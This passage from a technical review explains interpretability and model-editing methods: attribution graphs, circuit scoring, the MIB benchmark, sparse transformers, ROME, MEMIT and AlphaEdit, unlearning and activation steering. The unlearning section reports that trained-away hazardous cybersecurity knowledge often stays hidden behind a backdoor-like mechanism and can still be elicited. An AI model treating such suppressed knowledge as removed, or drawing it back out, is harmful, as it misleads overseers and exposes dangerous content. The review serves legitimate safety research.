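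Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the intervention holds the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The intervention strengths are also far from normal. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original activations. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. This shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not that they account for all of it at their ordinary strength. An engineer who needed such large changes for a repair should expect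 more side effects.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without corrections for the particular prompt, the best replacement model for Anthropic's 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues made this test fairly hard by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the corrections, the match is exact because error nodes supply whatever the replacement model misses, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. In the graph for one malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on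 the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see the features behind the model's refusal but not what had activated them.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the edges. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the changes in later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, good enough to choose candidates for further tests. They then disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for predicting the next step in a path than for predicting distant side effects, which engineers often most need to foresee.

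A cross-layer transcoder can also hide the steps where an engineer might want to intervene. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but the original model may use the full chain, and its Copenhagen and Denmark features may reinforce each other along the chain.

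By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, so explaining why it made up an answer may require finding out why these features were off. The engineer can find these inactive features by comparing the prompt with one that activates them.

### Attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the original graph showed only that the name came from the earlier "Sally". Such a graph would have been little help in the harm-pressure case, where the fault was in which answer the heads attended to.

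Kamath and colleagues, whose breakdown of attention scores was used in the harm-pressure study, added this information to the graphs in July 2025. They also calculate how much each attention head contributed to each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and connect only adjacent layers. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt studied.

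In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could detect at "Sally", the model gave generic aunt names instead. They had to remove the feature in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

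Tracing a path can also correct an engineer's guess about where to intervene. Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted, and others did so if it clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question, as an engineer might guess. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so editing them to correct facts about fruit could affect arithmetic.

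### Tools for open models

Anthropic's first graphs covered its own models. Hanna and colleagues' open library, circuit-tracer, lets anyone build and test graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open software stopped at 2 billion. Ready-made transcoders exist for Gemma-2 2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though the Qwen-3 set has only the simpler per-layer kind. Graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B can run in a web browser. The library itself needs a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

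Tracing a model that has no transcoders yet takes much more computing time, because they must be trained first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 processor takes about 210 hours for Gemma-2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma-2 9B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for this training, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also accepts images. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own neurons instead, which requires no transcoder and therefore no replacement model whose mechanisms could differ from the original's.

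### Scoring a circuit

An attribution graph explains one output. Other methods look for a circuit that handles a whole task, such as choosing between two names, usually among attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes the main methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves out any whose removal barely changes the result. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution to every connection, and EAP-IG, the toolkit's recommended default, does so with integrated gradients.

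*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists three criteria for a circuit. The circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the full model. It is minimal if every part is necessary. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Researchers test completeness by ablating random parts of the circuit and checking that the full model and the circuit alone still behave alike.

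A common score for faithfulness uses some measure m of performance:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here "circuit" means the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "nothing" means the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. For example, it may include the main heads for a task but omit the backup heads that compensate when those fail. Such a circuit can score 1 for faithfulness, but if an engineer relies on it and disables only the main heads, the behaviour will continue. Completeness is therefore especially important for removing a behaviour.

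The score also depends on how the engineer ablates the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) made small, reasonable changes to the method on published circuits and found that the scores often changed significantly. To see how this can happen, suppose the circuit adds 3 to the right answer's score and the rest of the model adds 1. On average over many texts, the circuit adds 1 and the rest adds 0.8. On one alternative prompt, the circuit adds 1 and the rest adds −1.

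| What replaces the ablated activations | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| The average over many texts | (3 − 1) / (4 − 1.8) | 91% |
| The activations from the alternative prompt | (3 − 1) / (4 − 0) | 50% |

The circuit is the same in all three rows. Readers therefore can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing which ablation method produced it, and comparing two circuits scored in different ways makes no sense.

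Even with one consistent method, the worse circuit can get the better faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same search method, and checked which performed better on held-out examples. In one set of tasks, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, with the highest rate for EAP-IG. An engineer should therefore choose between circuits by their performance on held-out prompts.

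The size of the circuit also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At the circuit size ACDC selected, ACDC's circuits retained 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG's retained 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to reach comparable faithfulness. EAP-IG ranks connections quickly, but a small circuit built from its top-ranked connections may not work.

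### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had tested their methods on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, provides common tests on four tasks: choosing between two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in a sum.

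For circuits, a method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from none of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark then computes two summaries from f(k), the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections:

CPR = average of f(k) over all sizes

CMD = average of |1 − f(k)| over all sizes

CPR rewards circuits that perform well, while CMD penalises circuits that differ from the full model in either direction. A circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. If one method's circuits scored 1 at every size and another's scored 1.4, the second method would do better on CPR (1.4 against 1) but worse on CMD (0.4 against 0, where lower is better). CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining a fault, because an engineer needs a circuit that behaves like the model, including the parts that suppress the fault.

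In the first results on the circuit track, the best circuits came from gradient attribution and from methods that learn which connections to keep. On the other track, the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary activations. Three teams entered eight methods on the circuit track in a competition later in 2025, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports notable gains. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores that several methods gave each connection. It also started a slower, more precise search from EAP-IG's scores, and did best when the combination included the result of that search.

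By October 2026, two newer methods for finding circuits were close overall. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on MIB's public test data. Matryoshka Attribution led on CPR, but most of its lead came from circuits that outperformed the full model. JuntaLearner led on CMD, even without tuning. These results can help in choosing a search method, but they don't show how often an edit based on the resulting circuit would fix a fault, because MIB doesn't test repairs.

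### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a perfect score would not make an explanation the only possible one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which they could list and test every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the model's behaviour without error, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several algorithms passed every patching test, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network.

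A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 might compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Or it might detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately. Both accounts give the right output for all four possible inputs, so testing outputs alone can't distinguish them. Patching often can, but Méloux and colleagues found that it sometimes fails to.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that, in language models, the circuits found by EAP-IG change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. But circuits with different connections can still reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits from separate groups of inputs, and these circuits did not consistently perform better on the group they came from.

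One reply to the non-uniqueness problem is that an engineer can use any explanation that correctly predicts what interventions will do within its scope, meaning the inputs and edits it is supposed to cover, even if it isn't the only true explanation. If two circuits both correctly predict that switching off a feature will fix the model's answer about the capital of Texas, the engineer can make that repair without choosing between them. This standard is reasonable for debugging if the engineer states the scope in advance and tests interventions whose results could contradict the explanation.

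The standard gives no assurance outside that scope, where side effects and failures on new inputs occur. Rival explanations are useful here because they often make different predictions. If one circuit uses the Texas features for the answer about Dallas and another relies mainly on the shortcut, the two explanations imply different effects of editing "Texas" on questions about Houston, so those questions belong in the test set.

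### Models trained to have simple circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron had only a few connections.

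They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

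The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention head then used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. A researcher still needed roughly a day to understand each of the three circuits studied closely.

Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a fault they had not been looking for. To decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two, the model averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checked whether the average exceeded a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.15, the model would treat the longer nested list as a flat one. The researchers tried long lists, and the model did make this mistake, as did dense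 models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the prediction held on inputs that had not been used to find the circuit.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers have an understandable role, which is not true of dense models.

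Gao and colleagues estimate, however, that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and circuits for harder tasks still contained nodes that served several functions. They do not expect sparse models to match the ability of the best dense ones.

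Gao and colleagues also tested a way to use a sparse model to debug a dense one. They trained the two to work in parallel, with small translators, called bridges, that convert activations between them at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one, then translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, intended to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. For larger models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

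## Changing or removing a stored fact

Wrong facts are easy to specify because an engineer can write down the question, the answer the model gives and the answer it should give, and can collect thousands of such cases. Partly for this reason, researchers have tested the debugging loop more on facts than on anything else.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching for finding where a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". They then run the model three times on a prompt containing the first two:

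1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The score for that activation is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(right answer, restored run) − P(right answer, corrupted run)

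Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the information matters. The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

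Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt. The peak in the middle layers is partly a product of the noise they added to the subject, since Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak when they replaced the subject with a different one instead.

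### An MLP as a store of keys and values

If an MLP recalls a fact, editing that MLP should change what the model recalls. The researchers tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second half of an MLP as a memory. The activations of the MLP's neurons form a list k, called the key. Multiplying k by the matrix W, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, gives the value v = Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. On this view, the key identifies the subject and the value holds what the model recalls about it.

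To find the key k\* for a subject, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. To find the new value v\*, it uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output that makes the new answer probable. The search also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise keeps its identity. Only then does ROME change the weights, with a formula that needs no further training:

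W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over a sample of keys from Wikipedia text, so it captures which directions are common among the layer's keys. The update has rank one, so it moves every neuron's output vector along the same direction, Λ, by differing amounts.

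Suppose a layer has two neurons, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. We want the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the update changes the rows of W from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1).

But the unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) now returns (0, 1.4) instead of itself. It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so the edit adds 0.6 of the gap to its output: (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1.4). Only keys at right angles to (1, 0) are unaffected.

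With a realistic C, ROME protects common keys better. If the sample contains (0.6, 0.8) ten times and (0.8, −0.6) once, the common key receives only 9% of the gap instead of 60%, but the rare key receives 118% instead of 80%. The choice of sample therefore matters, because ROME shifts side effects towards subjects that the sample seldom covers.

### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. They used false statements because a model may already favour a true one, which would make the edit look better than it is. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model should give the new location however the question is worded, but should leave other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. These were the results for GPT-2 XL:

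| Method | Edited statement | Rephrasings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The first two columns give the share of prompts on which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the old answer, which is correct for them, still has the higher probability. Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects, and limited fine-tuning often failed on rephrasings. ROME avoided both problems.

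The scoring is lenient, though. If the new answer has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, the edit counts as a success, even though the model would probably say something else. In a separate comparison, 15 volunteers read longer texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

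### Editing many facts

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its creators intended it for studying how models store knowledge, not for maintaining the models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT.

The first is to solve for all the new facts together. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and their gaps as the columns of R:

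Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of existing keys, multiplied by a number λ that sets how strongly to protect them. Meng and colleagues typically set λ to 15,000. ROME forces the edited key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT allows a small error in the new facts to reduce damage to the old ones.

The second change spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap, measures what remains, changes layer 4 to close a fifth of that, and continues until layer 8 closes the rest.

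After 10,000 edits with true answers from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and 89.7% when they were rephrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%. Fine-tuning also did far better than repeated ROME, with 69.6% accuracy on the edited facts and 24.1% on unrelated ones.

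MEMIT only discourages changes to existing knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule them out. They collect keys K₀ from 100,000 facts on Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix P then removes from each edit everything that lies outside those directions. This makes ΔPK₀ = 0, and so:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Every protected key returns its old value, however large the edit. With K_p for the keys of earlier edits, the whole update is:

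ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The table applies each formula to the two-neuron example. It uses the single-layer version of MEMIT, with λ chosen so that C₀ equals the realistic C above. AlphaEdit protects only the common key here, because protecting both keys would leave no free direction in two dimensions.

| Method | Edited key, aiming for (0, 1) | Common key | Rare key |
|---|---|---|---|
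| No edit | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| ROME, C = identity | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 0.2) |
| ROME, realistic C | (0, 1) | (0.51, 0.89) | (−0.38, 0.58) |
| MEMIT | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.56, 0.84) | (0.32, −0.12) |
| AlphaEdit | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.31, −0.11) |

In this example, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write only about 40% of the new value because both limit the size of the change. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for an edit. But every method changes the output for the rare key, which AlphaEdit's guarantee doesn't cover.

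The guarantee is also approximate in practice. Real keys have at least a small component in every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the sampled keys have very little component along it (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01).

### Where tracing points and where editing works

ROME edits a default layer chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

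For each fact, they compared two numbers at nine of the model's 28 layers:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Tracing restores five neighbouring layers at a time, and the tracing effect is based on the probability of the true answer. For the Space Needle, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. The rewrite score is based on the probability of a new, false answer before and after a ROME edit. If an edit raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.951, the rewrite score would be 0.95.

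If editing works best where the model stores the fact, rewrite scores should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised this only to 94.8%.

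Scores this close to the maximum may leave little for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on rephrasings and similar subjects. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of adding noise.

They then tried editing tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. They also used MEMIT and fine-tuning, on one layer or five. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The clearest relationship appeared in fact forcing, which edits the model to give the true answer even when noise is added to the subject, as in tracing. Few engineers would want such an edit, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using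 the trace to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An engineer using ROME would therefore do better to try several layers and compare the results on held-out questions than to choose a layer by tracing the fact. A successful edit also provides little evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, since the edit would probably have worked at other layers.

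Despite this result, causal tracing may still be right about where the information is during a run. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, which is also where ROME works best on average. Other ways of locating a mechanism may still be useful for editing, since the study covered only short factual prompts, whole layers, and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

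### Targeting the recall mechanism

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localization can help if it targets the right stage of recall. They distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract it and put it into the answer. Methods that measure effects only on the output, such as causal tracing, may favour the extraction stage. Editing that stage can change the answer to one question while leaving the model able to use the old fact to answer others.

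They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes on each layer's activations and chose the MLP layers where the sport rapidly became readable. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so for those facts they used patching, first to find the components that affect the answer directly, then to find the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

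Next they fine-tuned only the parts chosen by lookup, using a loss with three terms. The first rewards the new answers, the second preserves other facts in the dataset, and the third preserves predictions on general text. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model, the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing, and the same number chosen at random.

Edits to the lookup layers held up better than the alternatives when the question was changed to multiple-choice. They also had smaller side effects, and the old facts were less likely to return after further training. Probing showed that these edits changed the information inside the model more than the alternatives did. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues.

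The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether an edit could produce a new answer on a known prompt, and almost any layer works for that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer returned, and found that the choice of location mattered. Their test is more relevant to a repair that has to last. However, their method requires manual analysis for each kind of fact, and most of their tests edited only 16 or 64 facts at a time.

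### Implications that stay unchanged

Changing one fact should usually change others. If a footballer moves to a club in another country, the player's league, home stadium and teammates change too. RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for these changes, showed that editing methods often leave the related facts as they were.

The way ROME works explains some of these failures. The edited key appears when the model reads the subject's name. After an edit to "The Space Needle is in", the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with "the Space Needle", because that prompt doesn't contain the name. Meng and colleagues report that the link from landmark to city and the link from city to landmark need separate edits.

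Shortcuts are another likely cause. If an engineer edited Claude 3.5 Haiku to place Dallas in another state, the model's direct link from Dallas to Austin could still push it towards answering "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model can make up plausible facts that have no basis in evidence. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A repair therefore needs tests on related facts as well as on rephrasings of the original question.

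Tests can also overstate success by being too easy. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that scores fall when edited models generate answers under realistic conditions. A test that only compares the probabilities of two prepared answers can miss these failures, since the model might produce neither answer when writing freely.

### Damage from successive edits

Facts go out of date continually, so a maintained model would need repeated edits, and each edit can disturb earlier ones. In the two-neuron example with C equal to the identity, the first edit changed the output for the unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Suppose a second ROME edit restores that key's old output by adding (0.6, −0.6). The same edit adds 0.6 times that change to the first key's output, which becomes (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1). Repairing the side effect has therefore undone about a third of the original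 edit.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-J. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about subjects similar to the edited ones became steadily worse as edits accumulated, and the model lost some of the facts added earlier. ROME lost almost three times as many of these facts as MEMIT, but its edits always succeeded until the model broke down, whereas some of MEMIT's failed from the start.

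Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit for this problem. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in succession, with each of several methods:

| Method | Edited statements | Rephrasings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

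A model that chose at random between the old and new answers would score 50% in every column, so ROME and MEMIT had done severe damage. The damage depends on the model, since MEMIT still scored 98.6% on edited statements in GPT-J. AlphaEdit was clearly the best, but still lost about 22 points on similar subjects. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and CounterFact is designed to test close neighbours of the edited subjects.

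*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original code and obtained nearly the same scores. It also tested five small models that were not in the original paper, including Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B. AlphaEdit's advantage did not hold consistently across them. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, 91.7% of the edits succeeded, but the score on similar subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

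They attribute the uneven results to the code's assumptions about how a model arranges its weights and where it represents the subject. Phi-3, for instance, merges weight matrices that Llama keeps separate. If the code edits the wrong matrix or reads the key from the wrong token, the calculation protects the wrong directions. An engineer should check which matrix and token the code uses before applying an existing editor to a new model.

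Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits, testing after every 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000, the most tested in the original paper, but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also reduced general ability on two standard benchmarks and disrupted refusals on a third benchmark. Someone updating facts might not think to test refusals.

One of the original results did not reproduce. Fang and colleagues had reported that AlphaEdit made longer generated texts more consistent with the new facts, raising a similarity score from 24.1 to 32.4 in Llama 3 8B. Suresh and Hariharan measured 3.6 before editing and 3.4 after. The two groups may have calculated the score differently, since their results differ so much even before editing, but Suresh and Hariharan treat the discrepancy as unresolved. Until it is resolved, AlphaEdit's high scores are good evidence about short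 answers but not about longer text.

### Removing knowledge

Sometimes the goal is to remove knowledge without replacing it, for example because it is private or dangerous. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) groups existing approaches into three kinds: fine-tuning the model to lose the knowledge, editing individual facts in the weights, and changing internal representations to erase an attribute. Researchers generally call the first approach unlearning.

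After unlearning, a model may score lower on questions about the subject because it has lost the information, or because it still has the information but no longer uses it in its answers. A lower score alone therefore does not show that the information was deleted.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared each model's neurons with the original's to find out how each family of methods lowered the score and whether the facts were still there. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning generalised, training seemed to have added a mechanism like a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour when the subject comes up but leaves the knowledge largely intact.

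Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing a model's answers. Standard tests suggested that the model had forgotten specific information, but a controlled study with different questions and prompts found that it could still be made to recall it. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) attributes the problem to existing training methods, which adjust the model's outputs and can therefore succeed without changing its internal representations.

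Whether it matters that knowledge remains hidden in a model depends on the purpose of the edit. If a company wants its assistant to stop quoting an old telephone number, hiding the number may be enough. Hiding is not enough for dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot control what people do with the model. Even in a private model, later training might bring the knowledge back by accident. A developer who has measured only the model's answers should therefore describe the knowledge as suppressed rather than deleted.

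Deletion is difficult partly because models store facts redundantly. In the first part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so an engineer can interpret them. But the model recalls the fact through several paths, and removing one may leave the others working. Many erasure methods change only the MLP layers, although the model's input embeddings can also carry some of the knowledge.

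Guo and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because editing the lookup layers changed both the model's answers and what probes could recover from its activations. But they edited facts about athletes, which are much simpler than knowledge of a technical field, where thousands of facts and skills depend on one another.

Developers can also prepare for removal during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of the weights, so that developers can easily delete it afterwards. Anthropic has also developed GRAM, which builds removable modules of knowledge into a model as it trains. These methods avoid having to find the knowledge later, but they can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Anthropic has not tested GRAM on a model of frontier size or used it in Claude, and has measured its effects only on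 next-token prediction, not on practical tasks. Anthropic also warns that some abilities with both harmful and beneficial uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

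## Changing a behaviour by steering or switching off features

Fact editing changes the answers to particular questions, but many faults are broader, such as flattering every user or giving reckless advice on any subject. To address such faults, an engineer can change the direction that represents the behaviour, either in the activations while the model runs or in the weights.

### The operations

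The simplest operation adds a direction to the residual stream. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write it with h for the activation at one layer, v for a direction of length 1, α for the strength, and n̄ for a number that puts different layers on the same scale:

h′ = h + αn̄v

A negative α weakens the behaviour. The push is the same on every token, however strongly the feature is present. If "French" reads 5 on one token and 2 on another, subtracting 5 units leaves 0 on the first and −3 on the second. Projecting the direction out removes only what is there, so both readings become 0:

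h′ = h − (v·h)v

Clamping fixes a sparse autoencoder latent at a chosen value c. With fᵢ for the latent's current strength and dᵢ for its direction:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Setting c to 0 switches the latent off, and a high c forces it on. The formula adds only the difference, so it keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

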